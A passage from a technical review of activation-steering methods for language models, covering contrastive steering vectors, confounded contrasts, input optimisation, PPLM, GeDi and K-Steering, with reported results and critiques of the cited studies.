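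The vectors' lengths, relative to their average, varied about as much in datasets where steering worked well as in those where it worked badly, so variation in length was not the problem. It is therefore more reasonable to assume that one strength suits all inputs than that one direction does.

The other predictor was how well the two groups separate along the steering vector. Braun projected the activations onto it and computed

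d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of each group's projections. If the means are at 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. With standard deviations of 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily. A higher d′ also went with larger effects and fewer reversals.

When Braun used trained classifiers to choose the direction, the two classes separated completely even in datasets that steered badly. This is weak evidence that the model represents these behaviours clearly and that the mean difference misses them. Braun fitted each classifier to 1,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each, then projected those same activations onto the direction it chose. With so many dimensions, some direction will separate almost any 1,000 points, even if the labels are random.

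Agreement between the differences also may not cause good steering. Braun built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, some of which included an instruction or worked examples that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. These additions made the differences agree much more. When the prompts included instructions but no answer, ten pairs produced nearly the same vector as the full set for most datasets. Yet no kind of prompt steered clearly better than the others, and steering still moved between 29% and 43% of questions the wrong way.

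The differences probably agreed because they all contained the same instruction. Agreement is still useful for comparing behaviours that share a prompt format, but rewriting the prompts to increase agreement may achieve little.

The seven kinds of prompt also gave different vectors for the same behaviour, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. Still, behaviours that were hard to steer with one kind were usually hard to steer with the others. Braun concludes that a single fixed shift is often too simple for the behaviour. *IDEEA* (2026) instead groups the positive and negative activations into clusters, derives several directions for the same concept, and picks the one that best matches each new input.

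### New prompts and new kinds of question

Tan and colleagues also tested whether vectors still work when the prompt changes. They added a sentence that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, such as "You believe you are being watched by humans", either in the system prompt or before the question. Behaviours that steered well without the sentence mostly steered well with it (the rank correlation was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen), although steering was weaker on average.

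Vectors transferred somewhat better between two settings when the unsteered model already behaved similarly in both, though the correlation was weak. This is a drawback because people mostly want to steer a model towards things it doesn't normally do.

These questions were still multiple choice. Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) made a larger change in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*. They built vectors for Llama 3 8B and 70B from multiple-choice questions and tested them on 540 new questions meant to resemble what users ask, half offering two options and half open-ended. The 70B model graded every answer for the behaviour and for coherence, and the researchers multiplied the two grades.

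The combined grade did not clearly improve at any strength. The only sign of an effect was a faint upward trend between strengths −2 and 2. But Hao and colleagues averaged over all nine behaviours, so a few could have transferred well without clearly raising the combined grade.

More examples would probably not have helped. On multiple-choice questions from the original datasets, the vectors stopped improving at about 80 to 100 examples. Braun found that 150 pairs gave a stable vector for most datasets. Additional pairs reduce the noise in the average, but they can't make one direction fit inputs that need different directions.

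### Choosing a strength without losing too much capability

Stronger steering usually produces more of the behaviour until the model starts to break down. Hao and colleagues found that the share of answers matching the behaviour rose only up to a strength of about 2 in the 8B model and about 6 in the 70B model.

They conclude that larger models resist damage better, because the 70B model's answers stayed coherent at higher strengths. But steering hurt the 70B model more on MMLU. At a strength of 2, vectors built from 89 examples left the 8B model 3.7% above its unsteered score and the 70B model 8.4% below. With a single example, the 8B model lost 31% and the 70B model lost 60%. A model can therefore remain fluent while getting more answers wrong, so one has to measure both fluency and accuracy.

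Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, treats the choice of strength as a constrained problem: get as much of the behaviour as possible without losing more than a set amount of capability. The study covers the seven behaviours used by Panickssery and colleagues and four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 series. Raj divides the questions for each behaviour into one set for building the vector, one for choosing the settings and one for the final test, and then proceeds as follows:

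1. Build a vector at every layer, and give all the behaviours' vectors at a layer the same length.
2. Try every layer at strengths of −1 and 1. Around the best one, try nine layers at nine strengths from −2 to 2, and keep the layer with the largest combined gain in both directions.
3. At that layer, measure the steered model's accuracy on three benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation). Among the strengths that meet the capability limit, choose the one with the largest gain in behaviour.
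4. Freeze the layer and strength, and test them on new questions for both behaviour and capability. If they fail, that is the result, and nobody gets to choose again.

The capability limit in the third step is

min_k L_k(α) ≥ −ε

where L_k(α) is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy on benchmark k, and ε is the permitted loss. Raj uses limits of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points. A strength of zero is always allowed, so the procedure can choose not to steer at all. The largest gain available under each limit makes up what Raj calls the behaviour–capability frontier.

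Four models, seven behaviours and two directions (more of the behaviour or less) give 56 cases.

| Permitted loss | Cases with a strength other than zero | Of these, passed both final tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

The gains in behaviour carried over almost fully to new questions. Steering moved the average probability of the matching answer by 0.125 on the questions used to choose the settings and by 0.124 on the new ones. Under the strictest limit, settings usually failed because they reduced capability too much. Of the 24 chosen settings, 23 still changed the behaviour, but only nine stayed within the permitted loss.

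Some of those failures may be statistical, as Raj acknowledges. Suppose that, out of 1,500 questions, steering corrects the model's answers on 2% and makes them wrong on another 2%. Accuracy is unchanged, but the confidence interval for the change extends to about one point below zero, which is the maximum loss permitted.

Raj also tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have worked. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect on the behaviour, and vectors built from the same pairs with shuffled labels had almost none either. Random vectors did no better when scaled to change the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the contrastive vector did, measured by KL divergence. The contrast therefore contributes something beyond the size of the disturbance.

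The limit protects only the capabilities being measured. With a permitted loss of 3 points, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10 points on average. The test used only 64 problems, and in 42 of the 56 cases the drop could have been due to chance. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6% on average. It rose most where the added vector was long relative to the typical activation at that layer, a ratio that Raj reports so that readers can compare strengths across models.

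Steering had less predictable effects on open-ended answers than on multiple-choice ones. On a scale from 0 to 4, steering against sycophancy lowered the average grade from 2.29 to 1.35, and steering towards it raised the grade to 2.77. Steering in either direction lowered the grade for refusal, but raised the grade for hallucination from 1.86 to about 2.08. A steering strength chosen on multiple-choice questions therefore may not reduce hallucination in ordinary text, even if it also worked on new multiple-choice questions.

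### Contrasts that include something else

The mean difference contains everything that differs on average between the two sets of examples. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives an example from image generation. If the prompts for age contrast a young woman with an old man, the resulting vector changes gender along with age. To prevent this, the paper uses a language model to write balanced pairs and averages only over the tokens relevant to the concept.

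Style is harder to isolate, because formal and informal texts tend to cover different topics. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) reports an attempt to make a language model write more formal reviews. The model instead repeated the phrase "president of the Senate", because the features for formality also promoted the vocabulary of formal documents.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) measures how much a skewed choice of topics harms steering. For each of ten concepts, it compares two datasets of equal size, one with a natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single group of topics. The skew cut the steering score of a plain mean-shift vector from 0.565 to 0.306. The vector had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic direction, so it was mostly steering towards the topic.

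If 90% of the positive examples and 50% of the negative ones are about sport, the average difference between them contains 0.4 times the shift between sport and other topics. Collecting more examples with the same imbalance wouldn't remove that component.

Removing the topic direction from the vector raised the score to 0.583, but this requires knowing every example's topic. The paper's own method uses only the concept labels and reached 0.543 on the skewed data. It compares how the activations vary within and between the labelled concepts, and keeps the part of the vector that distinguishes those concepts.

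*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) looks for such mixtures by training a sparse autoencoder on many differences between positive and negative activations. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rebuilds each vector from a small number of learned directions. The researchers then steer with each direction separately to see what it does.

### Behaviours that are hard to write down

All these repairs assume that someone can write the contrastive pairs. This is easy if the goal is to make a model answer in German instead of English. It is much harder if the goal is to make it play a better move in a difficult chess position, because the writer of the positive example must already know the better move. Even then, the difference between two good-looking moves may depend on what happens twenty moves later, and there may be no single token or position where a good plan and a bad plan differ cleanly.

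A label can also cover several behaviours. Tan and colleagues suggest this as one reason why steering hardly worked on some datasets, because the model may have separate representations for what the dataset's writers regarded as one behaviour. Tan and colleagues also raise the possibility that the model doesn't represent the behaviour along a direction.

### Examples from the model's own training data

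In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) try to avoid writing new pairs by taking examples from the model's fine-tuning data. They reason that this data shaped the behaviour, so it should also reveal the right direction. They study refusal, which suits the method because safety training data already contains both requests the model should refuse and requests it should answer.

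One study used Tülu-3-8B, whose fine-tuning data is public, and built each vector from 128 examples with refusals and 128 with helpful answers. The score is the share of prompts on which steering switched the model between refusing and answering, averaged over the two directions. Vectors from three datasets in Tülu's own training mixture scored between 0.924 and 0.990, and vectors from four outside datasets scored between 0.730 and 0.977.

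Tülu's training mixture seems to contain good contrast data for refusal in general, not just for Tülu. On Tülu, examples from the model's own training data averaged 0.957 and examples from outside datasets averaged 0.891. The gap was even larger, 0.911 against 0.821, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which as far as anyone knows was not trained on any of these datasets. Examples from one dataset that Tülu's developers had left out of training also steered as well as those they had included (0.928 and 0.924). Most of the gap on Tülu comes from one weak outside dataset, without which the outside average would be 0.945.

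The score also counts a prompt as a success if any of the tested strengths works, so it can overstate how well one fixed strength would do. The vectors may have a confound too, because Bodin and colleagues read the activations at the end of the prompt, where the two sets differ in the kind of request as well as in whether the model is about to refuse.

Most developers don't publish their fine-tuning data. As a substitute, Bodin and colleagues tried membership inference, which scores how likely a model is to have been trained on a given example, and built vectors from the highest-scoring examples. On Tülu, whose fine-tuning data was in the pool, this improved the steering score by only 0.009 to 0.014 over random examples from the same pool. On the Llama model, whose fine-tuning data was not in the pool, it made the score worse by 0.058 to 0.454.

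### Optimising an input to produce the vector

Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, explores whether text found by a search can replace a steering vector, and whether a vector can then come from that text. The main behaviour is answering in German. Akar first builds an ordinary vector from paired German and English examples, and records the activations it produces at the fixed tokens between the user's prompt and the response. A search then looks for 20 tokens to append to the prompt that produce the same activations without the vector. It minimises

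L(s) = Σ ‖a(x, s) − t‖²

where x is the prompt, s the appended text, a(x, s) the activation it produces and t the activation to match. The sum runs over the fixed tokens and four layers. At each of 250 steps, the search tries many single-token replacements and keeps the best.

On 30 English prompts, adding the vector to Gemma-2-2B produced German answers 90% of the time, and the optimised text did so 87% of the time. Akar then recovered steering vectors from the text by running each prompt with and without its optimised text and subtracting the activations. Steering with the average of these differences gave German answers on 80% of the prompts. Steering each prompt with its own difference gave only 63%, probably because a single difference also contains accidental effects of the particular tokens. These tests used the prompts that had produced the recovered vectors, so the figures may overstate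 how well the vectors would work on other prompts. For refusal, the other behaviour in the study, the optimised text matched the original vector's effect less closely.

This doesn't yet solve the problem of missing pairs, because the search aims at activations that came from a contrastive vector. One could instead search for text that produces a desired output, then subtract activations in the same way. Akar tried only the first step, searching for text that makes the model begin with a fixed German sentence. The texts it found produced German answers on 37% of prompts for Gemma-2-2B and 83% for Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 87% and 97% when the search aimed at the vector's activations.

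## Gradients from an attribute model: PPLM

Recognising a property in a text is often easier than writing matched examples with and without it. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues built a steering method on this idea in *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), four years before the contrastive methods appeared. Their system, PPLM, connects a frozen language model to a small attribute model that scores text for a topic or sentiment. At every new token, PPLM computes which change to the language model's activations would raise the score, and moves them a little in that direction. Users can control a different attribute by swapping in another attribute model.

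### Combining a language model with a scorer

Write x for a text and a for an attribute, such as favourable sentiment. The language model supplies p(x), the probability of the text. The attribute model supplies p(a|x), the probability that the text has the attribute. PPLM aims at p(x|a), the distribution of texts that have the attribute, and Bayes' rule gives

p(x|a) ∝ p(x) p(a|x)

Suppose a language model continues "The film was" with "dull" 90% of the time and "wonderful" 10% of the time. The attribute model gives the "dull" version a 10% chance of being favourable and the "wonderful" version a 90% chance. Multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives 0.09 in both cases, so the words are equally likely under p(x|a).

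This is easy with two candidates and hard with whole texts. Uber's *Controlling Text Generation with Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), the same researchers' account for a general audience, considers the obvious approach of generating texts and discarding those that lack the attribute. If the attribute is rare, this can take exponentially long. PPLM instead intervenes during generation. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum,

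log p(x|a) = log p(x) + log p(a|x) + constant

so the activations should move in a direction that raises both terms. The resulting text only approximates a sample from p(x|a). The sum also makes it easy to combine attributes, since each one adds a term.

### Editing the cached keys and values

PPLM edits the keys and values used in attention, whereas the contrastive methods mostly add vectors to the residual stream. At each layer, the model computes a key and a value for every token. The key determines how much later tokens attend to that token, and the value is the information they receive from it. Software normally caches the keys and values to avoid reprocessing the whole text for each new token. Earlier tokens influence later predictions only through this cache, which is why PPLM edits nothing else. For example, after "The film was", an edit can change what "film" contributes to the prediction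 of the next word without changing the text.

Let H be the cache and ΔH the edit, which starts at zero. For each new token, PPLM does the following:

1. Run the language model with the cache H + ΔH, and compute the attribute model's score.
2. Run a backward pass to get g, the gradient of log p(a|x) with respect to ΔH.
3. Update the edit, and return to the first step until there have been between 3 and 10 updates.
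4. Run the language model once more to get the edited next-token distribution.
5. Blend it with the original distribution, and sample from the ten most likely tokens.

The update is

ΔH ← ΔH + α g / ‖g‖^γ

where ‖g‖ is the gradient's length, which PPLM computes separately for each layer. In this formula α is the size of one step, so the total strength also depends on the number of steps. With γ = 1, every step has length α however steep or shallow the gradient is. The sentiment experiments used γ = 1 and ten steps of 0.03, so the edit to a layer at one token could be no longer than 0.3.

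Unlike a probe's direction, a gradient taken from the output is zero for any number that doesn't affect the next word, such as the third number in the earlier invented model. PPLM would not change such a number.

### Word lists

The simplest attribute model needs no training. The user lists words for a topic, such as "planet", "galaxy" and "orbit" for space. The score is the logarithm of P, the total probability of a listed word coming next:

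log p(a|x) = log P, where P = Σ p(w) over the listed words

To see which way this pushes the model, take the gradient with respect to the logits. Under the softmax, log P equals the logarithm of the sum of e^z over the listed words minus the logarithm of the same sum over the whole vocabulary. Its derivative with respect to one word's logit is therefore

p(w)/P − p(w) for a listed word, and −p(w) for any other word

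Suppose two listed words have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, and a single unlisted word has the remaining 0.7. Then P is 0.3 and the gradients are

0.1/0.3 − 0.1 = 0.23

0.2/0.3 − 0.2 = 0.47

−0.70

The more likely of the two listed words gets the larger logit increase. Adding the gradient to the logits changes the probabilities to about 0.16, 0.40 and 0.44, so P rises from 0.30 to 0.56. The gradient shrinks as the listed words become more likely, so the next one is smaller (0.12, 0.31 and −0.44).

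PPLM follows the gradient past the logits and back through the layers to the keys and values, so words that aren't on the list can also become more likely. Given the opening "The issue focused" and a list of science words, the steered model first wrote about a question that had puzzled many philosophers, then used "laws", its first word from the list.

Dathathri and colleagues compared PPLM with weighted decoding, a simpler method that multiplies the probability of each listed word by 11. In the three-word example, this would raise P to 0.83. But it doesn't favor related words that aren't on the list, because all unlisted words keep the same odds relative to one another.

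### One-layer classifiers

Word lists suit topics better than sentiment, which often depends on more than which words appear. For sentiment, Dathathri and colleagues trained a single-layer classifier on labelled film reviews. Its input is the language model's final-layer output, averaged over the text. The classifier has 1,025 parameters for each of its five classes, which range from very negative to very positive, while the language model, a version of GPT-2, has 345 million in total.

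Using this classifier to choose the next token is difficult because its score depends on that token, which the model picks by sampling. A slight change in the activations usually leaves the sampled token the same, so backpropagating through the sampling step gives no gradient.

Two existing methods would get around this: REINFORCE, which estimates gradients by sampling tokens and scoring them, and the Gumbel-softmax trick, which replaces sampling with a smooth approximation. Dathathri and colleagues used neither because both would slow convergence, and PPLM already needs several updates for every token. They instead feed the model an average of all the tokens' embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input), weighted by the tokens' probabilities. If "wonderful" and "dull" each have a probability of 50%, the model receives the vector halfway between them. This average changes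 smoothly with the probabilities, so an ordinary backward pass can compute the gradient.

The estimate is biased, because a network's output for an average input generally differs from the average of its outputs. For example, suppose the two words have embeddings of 1 and −1 and the network squares its input. Each word alone gives an output of 1, but the halfway vector is 0, which gives 0. PPLM uses the estimate despite this error because it is faster to compute.

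The classifier also scores the text only up to the next token. The review "The film was dull at first, but I loved it" is favourable overall but sounds unfavourable up to "dull", so PPLM would push the model away from that word when steering towards favourable reviews.

### Why a high score is not enough

An attribute model is reliable only on text like its training data. Following its gradient can lead to activations and text quite unlike that data, with a high score even though the text is bad. Researchers had already found the same weakness in image classifiers, which can label a meaningless pattern with high confidence. Uber gives "great great great great great" as an example of what optimising only for positivity can produce. Word lists have a simpler version of this problem, because log P is highest when every next token is a listed word.

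PPLM has two safeguards, both of which use the original model's next-token distribution as a stand-in for p(x). The first is a penalty in PPLM's objective on the KL divergence between the edited and original distributions. Dathathri and colleagues found that a weight of 0.01 generally worked well, which seems light. In the three-word example, the step raised log P by 0.63. The KL divergence was about 0.15, so the penalty was only 0.0015.

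The other safeguard blends the two distributions just before sampling:

p_final ∝ p_edited^β · p_original^(1−β)

with β usually between 0.8 and 0.95. A word must now have some support in both distributions. Suppose the original model gives a word one chance in a million and the edit raises it to 50%. With β = 0.9, blending cuts this to about 13% before rescaling. In the three-word example, where the original model has no strong objection to the listed words, P only falls from 0.56 to 0.53.

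These safeguards fail if the steps are too large. With the opening "The potato" and the science list, a step size of 0.01 produced a passage about researchers at Johns Hopkins University. At 0.05, the text soon became "experiment experiment experiment", repeating a word from the list. Once the text contains a few repetitions, the original model probably also predicts more of them, so staying close to it no longer helps.

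Dathathri and colleagues used further measures against repetition in the word-list experiments. They took only three steps per token and edited only the keys and values of the five most recent tokens. They also divided each gradient by the largest gradient norm so far, because dividing by the current norm would stop the push from weakening as the listed words become more likely. In some examples, they stopped editing after 20 tokens, and the text continued without collapsing.

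The paper doesn't measure how much the penalty and the blending each contribute. Its main experiments compare text with and without the edit, and with and without reranking.

### Results on GPT-2

Reranking is a separate way to use the attribute model. The system generates ten samples, discards the repetitive ones, and keeps those with the highest attribute scores. Reranking needs no gradient, so it is a useful baseline.

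For topics, Dathathri and colleagues generated 420 passages per method, using seven word lists and 20 openings such as "In summary". For sentiment, they used 15 openings such as "The chicken" and generated 45 passages per method for each sentiment. Human annotators judged whether each passage had the target attribute and rated its fluency from 1 to 5.

| Method | On topic | Fluency, topic text | Correct sentiment | Fluency, sentiment text |
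|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Reranking only | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Edit only | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Edit and reranking | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

The paper's running text swaps the topic figures for unsteered and reranked text, but its results for individual topics agree with the table.

For topics, most of the improvement came from the edit. Ten ordinary samples rarely include one about religion or space, so there was seldom a good sample for reranking to select. Ordinary text is often positive or negative, so for sentiment, reranking alone did about as well as the edit alone, without the loss of fluency. Combining the two did much better than either alone.

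The edit alone raised success at positive text from 3.7% to 41.5%, but at negative text only from 34.8% to 37.8%, a difference the average doesn't show. Dathathri and colleagues also trained a classifier to steer towards clickbait. In that test, the edit alone lowered success from 36.3% to 33.3%, while adding reranking to the edit raised it to 60.7%.

The edit's main side effect was a loss of fluency, which automatic measures did not detect. The fluency score of the sentiment passages fell from 3.54 to 2.79, but their perplexity under a separate language model hardly changed (42.1 without the edit and 41.8 with it). Repetitive or oddly phrased text can still be easy to predict.

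The edit raised the share of texts that matched the target sentiment by 12 points, from 52.2% to 64.4%, according to a sentiment classifier trained on other reviews, and by 20 points according to the annotators. The classifier's baseline is high because it has to label every text positive or negative, so it matches the target about half the time by chance, whereas the annotators could answer "neither".

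Two of the topic results look like misprints. The paper's appendix gives 4.7% for space and 5.8% for computers with the edit alone, which would make the average over the seven topics 33.8% instead of the reported 46.9%. Figures of 44.7% and 57.8% would give the reported average. The paper describes these two topics as harder to control, but with reranking, military had the lowest result, at 27.2%, and computers had the second highest, at 64.4%.

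The paper also compares PPLM with reranking against other systems. CTRL is a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained from the start to respond to about 50 control codes. PPLM did slightly better than CTRL on the topics both could handle (56.0% against 50.0%) and slightly worse on sentiment (70.0% against 76.7%). PPLM also beat weighted decoding, by 47.8% to 35.7% on topics and by 61.1% to 18.9% on sentiment. But weighted decoding had no reranking, so part of PPLM's lead comes from choosing among ten samples.

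PPLM also did much better than a GPT-2 model that other researchers had fine-tuned with reinforcement learning to write positive text. The size of the gap is unclear because the paper gives that model's success rate as 13.3% in one table and 26.7% in another. The model was tested only on positive text, so the lower figure may be the higher one divided by two, as if both sentiments had been tested.

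### Reducing toxic text

To reduce toxicity, Dathathri and colleagues trained a one-layer classifier on toxic comments and reversed the sign of the gradient. They tested it on ten adversarial triggers, which are strings optimised to make GPT-2 produce racist text. Volunteers labelled 50 passages per trigger as toxic or not. The toxic share fell from 63.6% to 4.6%. This experiment used no reranking, so the whole reduction came from the steered generation.

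The results were much weaker for three ordinary prompts that each named an ethnic or religious group. The share of toxic passages fell from 10% to 6% for one prompt and from 12% to 4% for another, but rose from 8% to 10% for the third. With only 50 passages per prompt before steering and 50 after, none of these changes is statistically significant.

The large effect on the triggers is also hard to interpret. An optimised string may depend on very specific activations, in which case almost any disturbance could stop it from working. A random edit of the same size, like the random vectors Raj used as a control, would have tested this.

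### The cost of a backward pass at every token

Unlike a stored steering vector, PPLM needs new gradients for every token. A backward pass usually takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so ten updates with a word list take about as much as 30 forward passes. Ten updates with a classifier take about twice that, because the classifier needs a second pass through the model to compute the effect of the next token.

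*GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare et al., 2020) measured PPLM's slowdown on GPT-2-XL. Ordinary generation took 0.060 seconds per token and PPLM took 3.116 seconds, about 52 times as long. At these rates, a 100-token paragraph would take six seconds without PPLM and over five minutes with it.

That is tolerable for a story written offline, but not for a conversation. In *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models*, Madotto, Ishii and colleagues (2020) therefore used PPLM only to produce training data. They applied it to DialoGPT, a model trained on Reddit conversations, and collected responses that were positive, negative, phrased as questions, or about sport, business or technology. For each attribute, they trained adapters, small modules inserted after each layer, to reproduce those responses. They kept the original weights frozen, and each set of adapters added less than 1.5% to the parameter count. *Taming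 the Beast* (Madotto, 2021) describes this as distilling PPLM's responses into the adapters.

Generation took 0.123 seconds per token with the adapters and 148.5 with PPLM. Krause and colleagues measured a far lower time for PPLM on GPT-2-XL, so the two setups must have differed considerably.

The adapters also controlled the text better than PPLM. A separately trained classifier found the intended attribute in 70.0% of their responses, compared with 49.5% of PPLM's. Human judges also preferred the adapters on this measure. Training on many responses may have averaged out the errors of individual edits. But the adapters' vocabulary was less varied, and their negative responses relied heavily on words such as "horrible" and "terrible".

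PPLM also seems to have raised its classifiers' scores partly by exploiting their errors. The classifiers that guided it detected the intended attribute in 73.3% of its responses, 24 percentage points more than separate classifiers did. Some of that gap would exist anyway, because the separate classifiers learned from different data.

Adapters are less flexible than PPLM, since each new attribute requires another round of data generation and training. They also add trained weights to the network, so they fall outside activation steering as defined here.

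### What replaced it

Krause and colleagues also combined a language model with a scorer, but their system, GeDi, generates text without backward passes. It uses a smaller language model trained to write in two modes, such as positive and negative. Suppose "wonderful" has a probability of 0.08 in positive mode and 0.02 in negative mode. Ignoring the words before it, Bayes' rule makes it 80% likely to belong to positive text. Two forward passes of the small model give this figure for every possible next token. An ordinary classifier would need a separate pass for each of the 20,000 or more tokens in a typical vocabulary.

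GeDi then multiplies the main model's probability for each token by a power of this figure. It took 0.095 seconds per token on GPT-2-XL, over 30 times faster than PPLM, and controlled sentiment slightly better. It changes only the output probabilities, not the activations. According to *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection* (2026), more recent work also tends to modify the logits directly, often using reward model scores.

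Prompting has replaced PPLM for most everyday uses, because later models follow instructions such as "write a positive review". Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, tested 12 systems on the same prompts and scored them with the same classifiers. On the prompts from the 2019 paper, PPLM reached 82.2% for sentiment, above the 78.8% first reported. Over all the prompts, it averaged 73.8%, while Llama 2 70B Chat reached 90.7% with a plain instruction and GeDi reached 91.2%.

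This compares whole systems more than steering methods, because PPLM ran on GPT-2 and the Llama 2 model is about 200 times larger. The topic comparison, in which PPLM scored 72.1% and Llama 2 scored 55.6%, is unfair to Llama 2 because only the science and technology topic had matching PPLM word lists, and that topic was the easiest of the four for every system.

PPLM's sentiment accuracy fell from 73% to 60% when it also controlled the topic, and 52% of the texts had both the intended sentiment and the intended topic.

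PPLM took 37.4 seconds per text for sentiment, while the much larger Llama model took 1.9 seconds. With word lists, PPLM took 11.7 seconds, about as expected with three updates per token instead of ten. Its remaining advantage was that it used about 1.5 GB of memory, compared with 138 GB for Llama.

Fine-tuning is the other common alternative. According to *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025), it needs substantial data, requires retraining for each new attribute, and risks making the model less fluent and less varied. PPLM avoids retraining, but its results show that steering a frozen model can also make the text less fluent.

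## Classifiers, value functions and rewards that guide each response

PPLM is slow mainly because its scorer works on the language model's output, so every gradient must pass back through the language model. If the scorer takes an activation as input instead, the gradient passes only through the scorer, which can be tiny. But following that gradient can raise the score without changing the text, just as adding a probe's direction to an activation raises the probe's score. The methods below therefore need a test other than the score they optimize.

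### A classifier on activations: K-Steering

*Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, 2025) addresses steering towards several attributes at once, such as making a reply both cautious and concise. The simplest approach is to average the attributes' steering vectors, but this works poorly when the vectors conflict. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a cosine similarity of −0.45 between the vectors for a concise tone and an expert tone in Llama-3.2-3B. If both vectors have length one, adding their average moves the activation only 0.28 units in the direction of each, compared with 0.73 units for the casual and empathetic tones, whose vectors have a similarity of 0.46.

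K-Steering trains one classifier for all the attributes. The classifier has two hidden layers of 256 units, takes a single activation as input, and outputs a logit for each attribute. Its training data are activations from the last token of texts with a known tone or style. To steer, K-Steering defines the loss

L(h) = −(mean logit of the wanted attributes) + (mean logit of the unwanted ones)

and moves the activation against its gradient:

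h ← h − α∇L(h)

The first of the paper's two algorithms repeats this update, recomputing the gradient and shrinking the step each time. The other algorithm removes unwanted attributes in a single step. With v as the gradient of their mean logit, the edit is

h ← h − 2 (hᵀv / ‖v‖²) v

Oozeer and colleagues call this "projection removal", but the factor of 2 reverses the sign of the component along v instead of removing it. A component of 3 becomes −3. If the component was already −3, it becomes 3, which pushes the activation towards the unwanted attribute.

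A single step of K-Steering's first algorithm is more like averaging vectors than the paper suggests. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the step averages one direction per attribute, and those directions can conflict. But K-Steering computes them at the current activation, so they can vary between inputs.

The paper describes the edit as taking several orders of magnitude more compute than adding a stored vector. That is true of the edit alone, but both take little compute compared with running the language model. With activations of about 3,000 numbers, one step of the edit takes under 2 million multiplications per token, while a 3-billion-parameter model takes about 3 billion.

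### Whether the text changes along with the score

The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to write two sets of questions. ToneBank has 1,184 questions that suit several conversational tones, and DebateMix has 978 that suit ten debating styles, such as appealing to precedent or shifting the burden of proof. They compared K-Steering with contrastive activation addition (CAA) on three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. To combine attributes with CAA, they averaged the vectors. For each method and combination, they searched for the largest steering strength at which GPT-4o-mini still rated the text as coherent.

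They mainly measured how much steering raised the probabilities that a separate classifier assigned to the wanted attributes. They trained this classifier on held-out activations from the model's last layer. As a check, they had GPT-4o-mini grade how strongly the text showed those attributes, but only for the combination in each setting where the two methods differed most by the classifier's measure. The table averages the published results over five pairings of model and dataset.

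| Attributes combined | Rise in classifier probability, CAA | Rise in classifier probability, K-Steering | Grade for the text, CAA | Grade for the text, K-Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

K-Steering's lead is largest with one attribute, where there is nothing to combine. The paper reports that it beat CAA in every setting, but in the paper's own results CAA scored higher for pairs of tones on Mistral-7B, 0.12 to 0.09. With the architecture described, the classifier's probabilities sum to one, so the average over three wanted attributes can't exceed a third. This explains some of the decline in scores from one attribute to three.

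The grades differ much less than the classifier's probabilities. The text grader picked the same winner as the classifier in 10 of 15 cases, and random guessing would do at least that well about 15% of the time. With three attributes, the grader favoured CAA in three of five cases. The researchers had chosen the cases with the largest classifier gaps, where agreement should have been easiest.

Both methods can change the text. Oozeer and colleagues steered Llama-3.2-3B at every layer at once, using the best strength for each method, and had GPT-4o-mini compare the output with unsteered text. Most combinations scored near 0.8 out of 1. K-Steering scored higher than the other method on two of the six combinations, lower on two and the same on two. A higher classifier score can therefore accompany a real change in style, but it is a poor guide to which method changes the style more.

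Results for removing an attribute were also mixed. K-Steering's reflection did better than removing a mean-difference direction on six of ten debating styles but on none of the six tones, and it did much worse on the expert tone (0.43 against 0.70).

K-Steering appears to have smaller side effects than CAA. On 171 MMLU questions, its average accuracy matched the unsteered model's to three decimals in all six tests, while CAA lowered Llama's from 0.573 to as little as 0.528. But K-Steering's edits may have been too weak to change more than a few answers, possibly because its loss averages over every token position. The classifier processes each position separately, so averaging divides each position's gradient by the length of the text, and these prompts were long because they included worked examples.

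Ghasemi and colleagues object that a classifier ties the method to a fixed set of attributes, so adding or replacing one requires new labelled data and retraining. Retraining such a small network is quick, and a contrastive vector for a new attribute also needs examples. But adding that vector leaves the others unchanged, whereas the classifier must be retrained on all the attributes.

Their own method, ORBIT, combines contrastive directions without training. It finds the subspace that the directions span and rotates the part of the activation inside it towards the wanted attributes, giving most weight to those that the current token opposes. Their main measure is also stricter than K-Steering's average, because it is positive only when every wanted attribute improves. Under the average, a reply that becomes far more cautious but no more concise still counts as a success.

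### Predicting the reward of an unfinished response: RE-Control

A tone is often recognisable from a few words, but whether an answer is helpful may depend on how it ends. RE-Control, which Kong and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces the classifier with a value function. Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2026), in *Pref-CTRL*, describe a procedure with these steps:

1. Generate responses with the frozen model and record the last-layer activation at every token.
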